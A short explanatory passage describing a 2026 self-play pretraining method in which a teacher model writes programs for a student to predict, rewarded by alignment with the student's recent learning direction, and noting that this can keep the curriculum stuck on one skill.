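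Somebody also has to supply the target problems, and for many skills no good set exists. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) tries to do without one. Its teacher writes programs, and its student learns to predict their output. The reward is high when the gradient from a program points in the direction the student's parameters have moved over the last half of training. The idea is that the effects of learnable patterns add up over time, while those of accidental details do not, so a program that outputs coin flips should earn little reward.

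This reward uses the student's own recent history instead of an external target. If the student has spent half its training getting better at sorting lists, list-sorting programs will best match the direction of its learning. The teacher could then keep writing them for as long as the student keeps improving, and without a target set, nothing in the reward would indicate that the student needed to learn something else.
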